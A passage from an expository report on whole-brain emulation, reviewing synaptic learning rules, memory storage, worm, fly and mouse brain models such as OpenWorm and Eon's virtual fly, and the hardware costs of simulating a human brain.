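where e is the firing rate of the cell that responds to the odour, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, w₀ is the connection's original strength and η is 0.000005. If the first cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, the connection loses 1% of its original strength in one trial.

After 30 trials, the neurons that promote approach had almost stopped responding to the punished odour, but their response to another odour had changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour about 85% as well as an untrained model would, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. With a different rule, in which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens the connection, a simulated fly learned and unlearned the same odour four times in a row.

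This is real progress over models with fixed synapses, but Asis supplied both the learning rule and the punishment signal. The odours also activated nearly identical sets of neurons until Asis reversed the effect of 44 neurons and multiplied the strength of one set of connections by eight. With a multiplier of six, the model learned about half as much. Asis also built in the forgetting by setting the weakened connections to recover at 1% per trial, so they kept 74% of their weakening after a pause of 30 trials.

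*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), another study of the same brain region, suggests why success at learning is weak evidence that a model is right. It compares the fly's real wiring with altered versions in a model that learned 60 odours in sequence. The real wiring did better when one group of cells was relatively quiet, so anyone who tuned the model to learn well would choose that setting. But recordings from real flies show that these cells are much more active, in the range where the model with the real wiring fails.

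### Watching a synapse change

Researchers cannot map a brain's synapses both before and after an animal learns something, because such maps require dead tissue. Comparing the two maps would be the obvious way to find the rules by which learning changes synapses. Researchers can watch some synapses change shape in a living brain, but not throughout the whole brain. Comparing maps of a trained animal and an untrained one is a poor substitute, since their brains would have differed anyway.

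One partial solution is to record changes in the tissue itself. In a panel discussion published as Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), Andrew Payne of E11 Bio described dyes that mark changes in synapses at different times while the animal is alive. A single scan after death could then show the synapses' state at death and one or two earlier states. This would help in mice, but it would give only a few snapshots of changes that take minutes to weeks, and it would not work on a human brain that had not been dyed before death.

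The alternative is to measure neurons in dishes, one condition at a time. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI discussed earlier includes a rough estimate of the cost. A laboratory would grow a human neuron from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate it in a controlled way, preserve it and record its molecules under a microscope. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time. A million measurements in a year would need about 60 microscopes and cost around $100 million. A hundred million would need about 6,000 microscopes and cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

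Suppose there were 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers tested each type with every combination of 10 patterns of input, 10 levels of one neuromodulator and 10 lengths of time. That would take a million measurements. Adding two more neuromodulators at 10 levels each would raise the total to 100 million. Researchers would need different neurons for each length of time, because the final step of the measurement kills the cell.

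The estimate also assumes that neurons grown in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain, which the calcium experiments make doubtful. Laboratories could easily correct the calcium level, but a dish cannot reproduce years of development or the signals a neuron receives from the rest of the brain. If the rules differ, taking more measurements in dishes would make the results more precise but would not remove the error.

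Simulating the molecules in a synapse would show every moment of the synapse's change without experiments in a dish. It would currently cost far more than those experiments, roughly $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement. Better algorithms might greatly reduce that cost, but the simulation would still need accurate data on how the molecules react.

### Where the brain keeps memories

For an individual replica, builders also need to know what stores a person's existing memories. Most neuroscientists think that the main store is the pattern and strength of synapses. Abraham and colleagues describe four tests of this idea, which an earlier group of researchers proposed:

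- Learning should change synapses in a way that researchers can detect.
- Blocking those changes should prevent learning.
- Reversing them afterwards should erase the memory.
- Making the same changes in an untrained animal should create the memory.

The evidence on the first three tests is good. In one experiment, researchers used light to shrink the synaptic spines that had grown while an animal learned a movement, and the animal lost the skill. In another, researchers weakened the synapses that carried a fear memory, and the animal stopped reacting. When they strengthened the synapses again, the fear came back. When two memories shared many of the same neurons, changing the synapses for one left the other intact. The fourth test is the hardest, and there is very little evidence that anyone can pass it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that there is still no "conclusive proof" that memories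 reside at synapses.

In the main alternatives, some of the memory is stored inside the cell. A neuron can become easier to excite, which affects all its synapses at once. It can also add chemical tags to its DNA that keep particular genes on or off for a long time. In 2018, the laboratory of David Glanzman, who co-wrote the review, reported that injecting RNA from trained marine snails into untrained ones made them react more strongly to touch, as the trained snails did. This general increase in sensitivity is a very simple kind of learning, and it is hard to see how an injection could transfer the memory of a particular event.

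Hibernation is another puzzle for the simplest version of the synaptic view. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) cites evidence that hibernating animals lose about 50% to 65% of their synapses yet keep their memories. The synapses that matter may survive, or something else in the cell may help rebuild the lost ones. The first explanation would be good news for anyone hoping to copy a brain, because it would mean memories can survive the loss of many synapses.

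The evidence that memories are stored in synapses is much stronger than the evidence that they are stored in tags on DNA. It was unclear how widely neuroscientists agree on the synaptic view, so Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed them in *What are memories made of?*. A human project would still have to settle the question before scanning anyone, because a perfect map of the synapses would miss any memory held in DNA tags.

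### A prize for reading a memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to anyone who can work out a "nontrivial" memory from a map of an animal's synapses alone. There is no sign that anyone has won it. The Society for Neuroscience's *Satellite Events* lists a discussion of recent progress towards this goal in the programme for the group's meeting on 16 November 2026. The group also gives smaller awards for promising research. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) originally planned four of these a year, worth $25,000 each.

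At the 2025 panel, one specialist in fly brain wiring doubted that anyone could read a memory from a complete map of a mouse's brain. Several panellists preferred to start with songbirds. A young male zebra finch learns one song, and according to a popular theory, a chain of neurons in its brain produces the song by firing in sequence. Michał Januszewski of Google Research suggested that someone might use a map to work out how many syllables a bird's song has and how long each lasts. Another panellist wanted a harder test, such as telling apart several songs that one bird had learned.

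Copying a memory could be possible even if nobody wins the prize, because a replica could reproduce a memory that nobody can read. The copied computer chip, similarly, could run Donkey Kong for people who had no idea how it worked. But a winner would provide the best evidence yet that a map of synapses contains the memory. Without such evidence, the builders of a human replica could find out whether their map contained the person's memories only by running the replica and asking it questions.

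### Finding the rules only once

A generic replica would avoid some of these problems, because it would have no old memories to recover.

| Problem | Generic replica | Individual replica |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | Needed | Needed |
| Rules from a dish may be wrong | Affects it | Affects it |
| Reading the strengths of existing synapses | Well enough for a working brain | Well enough to keep memories |
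| Finding where old memories are | Not needed | Needed |
| Differences in update rules between people | Can use typical rules | Must match the person |

A generic replica still needs a mechanism for storing new memories, so its builders could not entirely ignore the molecular alternatives. They would also have to decide what it knows at the start. If they modeled it on a newborn's brain to avoid copying anyone's memories, it would need good update rules from the first day and perhaps years of experience before it behaved like an adult.

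The best reply to all this is that researchers may need to find the rules only once. Every person's neurons use largely the same genes and proteins, and LTP works in very similar ways in mammals and marine snails. If people's brains differ mostly in their wiring and synapse strengths, the field would pay to find the rules once, and each later replica could reuse them. Even if that cost $10 billion, it would be a tenth of the estimated $100 billion for a first human wiring map.

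This is a good argument about cost, and it probably holds for the general form of the rules, but it may not hold for the constants in them. Synaptopodin shows that one protein can reverse a synapse's response, and common drugs such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories without making people incoherent. A replica with somebody else's constants might therefore start with the right memories but learn, and gradually change, like a different person. Its builders could try to adjust the rules using the person's genes, once they knew which differences mattered. Even if people share the same rules, finding them the first time is no easier, and researchers still need a way to check them in a living brain.

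## How close the worm, fly and mouse models come

People who think a replica of the human brain is a long way off often add that no one has come close to replicating the brains of even much simpler animals. The roundworm and the fruit fly are the fairest test of that claim, because biologists have complete wiring maps of both and can compare a model with the living animal.

How close a model comes depends on what it has to match. A model might include most of an animal's neurons but produce only one behaviour, or produce several but learn nothing. It might also match the animal only until someone disturbs it, for instance by silencing a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored well on all ten, and on some dimensions every model fell short. Asterisk proposes a demanding test in which a simulated worm should react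 to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, without its errors building up over time.

### Forty years of worm models

The worm's wiring map, published in 1986, took about 15 years to make. The project's computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes), so John White and colleagues traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map combines images of five worms and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. Biologists have since made about ten more maps, each from a single worm.

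Models followed slowly. A computer model of the worm's crawling appeared in 1991, and two teams planned fuller models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head but did little else. The group knew the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. As with the lobster models, such values can reproduce a behaviour without matching the real ones.

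OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began with a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, joined him, and by early 2011 they had assembled a loose group of academics to build a complete, open-source simulation of the worm. Their software connects model neurons to a simulated body. In the version published in 2018, information travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not sense the results of its own movements. Biologists had measured few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. Asterisk reports no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain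 over the past ten years, and attributes this to a lack of data.

David Dalrymple's Nemaload project at MIT aimed to collect the missing data. OpenWorm mostly used data from dead worms. Dalrymple wanted to disturb a living worm's brain many thousands of times and record the effects, using optogenetics, in which genetic changes let researchers control neurons with light. In 2011, Dalrymple expected someone to solve the problem by 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012. The idea was sound but early, because biologists had first used optogenetics in worms only in 2005 and still struggled to track neurons in a moving animal. Randi and colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in 2023.

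BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, builds on parts of OpenWorm. It simulates 136 neurons, about 45% of the worm's total, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. Its simulated body has 96 muscles, and what the worm senses now changes as it moves. The model reproduces one behaviour, a realistic zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders checked five model neurons against electrode measurements and set the parameters of the other 131 by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error in these correlations was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. To get this close, the builders did not strictly require each synapse to excite or inhibit as its known transmitter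 suggests, so the model may produce the right activity through the wrong mechanisms. When they removed the neurons' branches or the connections between them, the simulated worm no longer moved forward properly. This shows that the model depends on its structure, but a stronger test would be to do the same damage to a real worm and compare the two. No worm model yet includes peptide signals.

Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worm's biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. On that trend, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the network would still simulate the brain rather than emulate it.

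### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Work on the fruit fly started later but has gone further. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the wiring in an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned an earlier version of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model.

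Every neuron in the model is a point neuron with the same electrical properties, taken from earlier work on flies. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and follows two equations, with time in milliseconds:

- **Voltage:** dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
- **Input:** dg/dt = −g / 5

Here g is the neuron's input at that moment. When another neuron fires, g jumps by W × n after a short delay, where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons and W is 0.275 mV. If the sending neuron is inhibitory, g falls by the same amount. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and returns to rest. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

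W is the only number that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The exact value of W mattered little. Lowering W by 30% reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%.

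The wiring mattered far more. The sugar signal reached MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random.

To test the model on neurons it had not been fitted to, the researchers used light to activate 106 neuron types in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The table compares the results with the model's predictions.

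| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, because most types don't make the proboscis extend. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false positive.

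These results make up most of the model's headline score of 91% correct on 164 predictions. Without them, the score is 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one fitted number, and some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

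Some of the model's errors seem to come from biology it leaves out. The model has no activity until someone stimulates it, and even a strong sugar signal activated only 455 of its 127,400 neurons. In a real brain many neurons fire all the time, so one neuron can act by silencing another. A cell type called Phantom probably makes the fly feed by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise suppress feeding. The model missed this because it had no activity to inhibit. It also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on peptides that the model doesn't include.

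The model also has no gap junctions, no hunger or thirst, and no learning. Its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so Shiu and colleagues recommend comparing broad differences between conditions instead. The model treats the transmitter glutamate as inhibitory, although it can excite or inhibit in flies. If the model treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes would no longer suppress feeding, and false alarms in the proboscis test would rise from 1% to 16%.

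According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their natural resting levels.

### Eon's virtual fly

This model became famous in March 2026 as part of a system that seemed much more complete. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had used a copy of a fly's brain to control a simulated body. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain" and said that a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind", Futurism reported.

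Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes combining published parts: the brain model by Shiu, who now works at Eon; the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues; and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes events such as touching sugar to the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Separate controllers turn these signals into movement. The table shows what each part contributed.

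| What the fly does | From the brain model | From added parts |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | A signal for forward speed | The leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Turns | Signals from two types of steering neuron | How sharply it turns, and the leg movements |
| Grooms | A signal to groom when "dust" activates touch neurons | The movements of the forelegs |
| Eats | Activity in MN9 when the fly tastes sugar | The conversion of that activity into movement |
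| Sees | Very little effect on behaviour | Activity from the separate visual model |

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. They compare these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. Setting the strengths by hand is a reasonable shortcut for a demonstration, but a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. In experiments, headless flies could still walk backwards, but walking forwards and grooming required the brain's full network of descending neurons, according to EPFL's *Fruit fly brain shows how simple commands turn into complex behaviors*.

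Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the wiring only selects from a short list of ready-made behaviours. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. This is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, though it does not mean the wiring did nothing. In the 2024 study, sugar almost never activated MN9 once the connection strengths had been shuffled. Eon's fly would therefore probably not have eaten with shuffled strengths, which would be easy to check by running the demonstration that way.

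Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington gave another reason for caution. They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained it to walk using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It learned to walk even though worms don't have legs. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected to the body in the same way might walk too.

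How far this applies to Eon's fly depends on how Eon built it. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while Eon Systems describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. By Eon's account, nobody trained the brain model to walk, so the two cases differ somewhat. In both, though, lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is right, since a separate group has made a simulated fly walk and fly realistically without any fly wiring.

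Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. That figure is the score of the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Most of the predictions scored were about whether activating a type of neuron would extend the proboscis. The figure does not measure how well Eon's fly walks or grooms.

Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the result was not a full copy of a fly, and suggested "embodied model" as a better name. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the memory-reading prize described earlier and advises Eon, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed definitions and ways to measure success before anyone makes such claims. Connecting a whole-brain wiring model to a body that responds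 to its surroundings is useful engineering, so fly researchers would probably have welcomed a plainer description.

### The male fly's nervous system

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, which in a real fly turns the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. The nerve cord is included in a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which was first released in 2025 and described in a 2026 paper in *Cell*. The map has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and roughly 33,000 of them are in the nerve cord. Modellers can now follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that run to the muscles. They still have to estimate how the body responds, because the map does not include it.

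In 2026 programmers connected the map to video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64 (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined some of these demonstrations. The model that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, and that program could have learned the game without the wiring. Mineault considers running a full loop from sensation to movement through the intact wiring an unsolved research problem. One attempt is the model mentioned earlier that connects an untrained brain and nerve cord to a body.

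### Pieces of a mouse

Schons writes that researchers have models only of regions of the mouse brain. Billeh and colleagues described an important early one in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020). It had about 230,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the mouse's total. No detailed wiring map of the primary visual cortex existed yet, so they assigned connections using statistical rules about which classes of cell tend to connect, then tuned the model until its activity resembled recordings from awake mice.

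The model has two versions with the same connections, one with detailed neurons and one with point neurons. The two produced similar distributions of firing rates. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy a brain with simple neurons, but firing rates are an easy test, because two models can have the same average rates and still respond differently to a particular image.

Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. After a little extra training on a new mouse, the network could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to new videos and to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as moving dots and noise patterns. Few brain models have passed a test like this, since most do well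 only on material similar to their training data.

The network simulates part of the visual system very well, but it does not contain the mouse's wiring, and its artificial units do not stand for particular neurons. It also needs recordings from each new animal, and nobody can record most of a human brain in that way. Its most useful result for emulation may be that Wang and colleagues could predict a neuron's anatomical type, and something about its connections, from what the network had learned about that neuron's responses. This suggests a link between structure and function in mouse cortex, although emulation would require predicting function from structure.

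### From the worm to the human brain

Whether any of these models comes close depends on the measure. The fly model includes over 90% of the brain's neurons and can often predict the effect of activating or silencing one type of cell. But no model reproduces more than a few of an animal's behaviours, and none learns unless someone adds a learning rule, as Asis did for the fly.

Many sceptics also conclude from the worm that a human replica must be a very long way off. Biologists have had the wiring of this 300-neuron animal for 40 years, and still nobody has a model that behaves like the worm. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

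The failure was due to a lack of data, not computing power. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than the worm has, but argues that data is unusually hard to get from the worm. As it crawls, its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no software can follow. The best recordings capture less than a third of the neurons of a worm that can move. Even in a worm held still, the share is lower than in a larval zebrafish, which has over 300 times as many neurons, so the smallest brain is not necessarily the easiest to copy.

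The field is also tiny, as Schons points out, and for much of the 40 years hardly anyone was trying to emulate the worm. OpenWorm was a part-time collaboration, and Nemaload ended after about a year. Larson said in 2021 that the field needed a dedicated institute to bring its specialists together, and it still does not have one.

These replies weaken the argument considerably but do not defeat it. The worm problem remains unsolved for lack of effort, but more effort might not solve it. Schons's point about recording also counts against a human replica, because a human brain is much harder to record than a crawling worm. If the worm models failed for lack of recordings, builders of a human replica would face a worse shortage, unless they could learn to infer what neurons do from preserved tissue.

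The success of fly models may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what mammalian cortex does. The fly may therefore make emulation look easier than it is, while the worm may make it look harder because it relies heavily on peptides.

Flies and young zebrafish may soon provide a better test than the worm. Schons expects that someone could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as either animal's, within three to eight years, or by about 2034. The worm's recording problems are less severe in both animals, although air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter light. If well-funded teams miss that date, sceptics will have a stronger example than the worm. Success would make the worm a weak argument,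 though a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

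## Large simulations, brain-like chips and grown brain tissue

The worm and fly models have few neurons and copy the wiring of real animals. Some of the largest simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how those neurons should connect, so the builders let a computer choose most of the connections at random.

In news reports, "artificial brain" usually refers to one of these simulations, a machine built from neuron-like chips, or a small piece of living tissue grown from human cells. Each has some of a brain's parts, sometimes in enormous numbers, but a copy also needs those parts in the right arrangement. The fly model almost never responded properly to sugar after its connection strengths were shuffled, even though it still had every neuron.

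### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a human-scale simulation called the Digital Brain. The version published in 2024 has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

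The wiring came from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the project's senior scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers divided Feng's brain into 23,863 cubes, each 3 millimetres wide, and built the network in three steps:

1. They gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which came to about 834,000 for a typical cube of cortex and 42.5 million for one in the cerebellum.
2. They estimated how strongly each pair of cubes is connected, using diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves along bundles of axons.
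3. A computer drew the individual connections at random from those estimates. Within each cube of cortex, it followed a layered pattern based on the visual cortex of cats.

At the density of the mapped human sample, a cube of cortex this size would contain about 4 billion synapses, and the scan shows none of them. Only 0.72% of the possible links between cubes had a strength above zero, so about 4 million measurements determine the wiring of the whole brain. Diffusion MRI also cannot show which direction signals travel along a bundle. The researchers assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

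Even the number of synapses is lower than the published total suggests. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs and each neuron in the cerebellum 100, while a real neuron may have 10,000 or more. These averages give about 24 trillion connections, half the published total. That total probably counts each connection twice, because each one acts through two types of receptor. If so, the model has about 6 million connections for every measured link between cubes.

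The model also leaves out signal delays between neurons, most types of ion channel, and learning. It falls short of the minimum standard for an emulation because it has no accurate connectome.

### What its match with brain scans shows

Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of Feng's brain at rest. The average correlation between the simulated and real signals was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the researchers had adjusted the strength of the synapses in each cube until the model followed those same recordings. They also chose the time lag between the two signals that gave the highest correlation. The figure therefore measures how well they could fit the model to the data, and is little evidence of whether the model could predict anything new.

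The researchers fitted the model on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and about 100 connections per neuron, and then transferred the results to larger networks, which produced very similar fMRI signals. This saves a great deal of computing. But if a network with 430 times fewer neurons can produce nearly the same scan, matching the scan cannot show that a model has the right number of neurons, let alone the right wiring.

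In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures and rated how pleasant each one was, in 30 trials. The researchers worked out what input would make the model's primary visual area match Feng's, then let the activity spread through the rest of the model without further fitting. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual area but averaged 0.53 across the brain, so the model accounted for about 28% of the variation in the signal. It did best in the cerebellum, at 0.79, and worst in the brainstem, at 0.35.

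Regions with more connections to the visual area tended to match better, so the large-scale wiring probably carries some real information. The model's activity also predicted Feng's ratings, with a correlation of 0.575. However, the model's input came from Feng's visual cortex during the same trials, not from the pictures themselves, and the formula that turned brain activity into ratings came from Feng's real scans.

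The Digital Brain may become a useful model of how activity spreads between brain regions, which could help doctors study disease. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting fMRI signals only partly validates the model. fMRI cannot show whether any particular neuron behaves correctly.

### More detail, and more synapses

Large simulations have improved since then, although none has solved the wiring problem. In November 2025, teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo presented a model of the whole mouse cortex. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that it has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The model divides each neuron's branches into many compartments, which makes it far more detailed than a model that treats each neuron as a single point.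 It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

The university overstates the model by calling it a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex. The builders had no complete wiring diagram to copy, so they used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections in the mouse brain. The video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, which is easier to imitate than the cortex of an active animal. Arkhipov called the work "a technical milestone", GeekWire reported, and Yamazaki called it "only the first step".

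Modellers who lack data on the brain's wiring can fill it in with estimates. Blue Brain, an older Swiss project, did this in a detailed model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its software placed neurons with realistic shapes in a virtual block of tissue and connected them wherever their branches came close enough. It then removed connections until the density of synapses matched experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues report the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that this makes a brain realistic only "in the statistical sense". The human tissue sample described earlier supports the objection, because choosing partners at random produced fewer strong connections than the real tissue had.

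The next increase in simulation size may come from JUPITER, a German supercomputer that can perform more than a billion billion operations a second. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) calculate that JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is slightly more neurons than the human cortex has, with a realistic 5,000 synapses each.

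This figure is a projection. The largest network the researchers ran used 1,024 GPUs on a different machine and had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, so the JUPITER network would have nearly 40 times as many synapses. To study configurations too large to run, the researchers had four GPUs build their share of the network without simulating any activity. This tests whether the network fits in memory but not how fast it would run. The test network was random, with any neuron able to connect to any other.

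Golosio and colleagues also tested their software on a more realistic network, a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. It represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch and has about 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 GPUs it ran about 15 times slower than real time. The new method cut the time needed to build the network from 686 seconds to 56. Builders of a replica would need similar advances in software, but they would still have to specify how the neurons connect.

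### How much memory a human brain would need

Synapses take up most of the memory in a brain simulation. Each one might need 20 bytes, enough for five numbers, such as its strength, the neuron it leads to and its recent activity. If a human brain has 150 trillion synapses, storing them all would take 3 petabytes.

- **Memory:** 1.5 × 10^14 synapses × 20 bytes = 3 × 10^15 bytes, or 3 petabytes.
- **Chips:** 3 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 37,500 chips.

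The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, which would cut the number of chips needed to about 10,400. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole network. Schons gives a similar figure of 20,000 GPUs for a human-scale model with the simplest neurons.

The Digital Brain needed much less memory because it stored less information. Its GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or about 224 terabytes in total, less than 5 bytes for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses. Golosio and colleagues say it does not store information about individual synapses. If so, its software would need changes before it could hold a real connectome.

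### How many operations it would need

The number of calculations a simulation needs depends on how detailed its neurons are and how often it updates the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a point neuron. A model that follows a neuron's ion channels needs a few hundred to well over a thousand per millisecond, and a neuron with several compartments needs roughly that many for each compartment.

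Many programs update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, even when nothing has happened there. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In recordings from human cortex, neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second, so an event-driven program skips nearly all of these updates. Each remaining update takes more work, because the program has to calculate everything that changed since the last spike.

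The table gives rough estimates for a whole human brain running at natural speed. It assumes one spike a second.

| Part of the model | Assumed cost | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 40 operations per millisecond each | 3 × 10^15 |
| Neurons with five compartments | 5,000 operations per millisecond each | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses updated at each spike | 100 operations per update | 1.5 × 10^16 |
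| Synapses updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 8 operations per update | 1.2 × 10^19 |

An H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations of this kind a second. Point neurons with event-driven synapses would therefore need only about 300 chips for arithmetic, and five-compartment neurons would need about 6,600. Both are well below the 37,500 chips needed for memory. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 180,000 chips.

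Fetching data is a bigger difficulty than arithmetic, however, because chips do it much more slowly. Updating every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds means reading 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take around 10 million chips. An event-driven program would read the same data about once a second, which 1,000 chips could do in ideal conditions. Sending spikes between chips causes further delays, which are harder to estimate.

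Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it is getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and that of links between chips by 1.4. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese supercomputer in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

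Real simulations therefore run much more slowly than the arithmetic suggests. Lu and colleagues estimate that simulating ten times as many synapses would require about nine times the hardware, or some 126,000 of the GPUs they used, and the result would still run far slower than real time. A slow replica would still be a replica, but it would be hard to test. At a sixty-fifth of natural speed, checking whether it still remembered something after a simulated day would take more than two months, and checking whether its character stayed stable for a simulated year would take 65 years.

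### Whether computing power still supports the sceptical case

AI companies have already built much of the hardware that a replica would need. The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario estimated that the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The 37,500 H100s needed to hold a human brain's synapses would be less than 0.1% of that. The first version of xAI's Colossus data centre had 100,000 H100s, with nearly three times the memory needed. At a typical rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 37,500 chips would cost $75,000 an hour. Running thousands of copies would be too expensive, but a project that had spent $100 billion on a wiring map could afford to run one.

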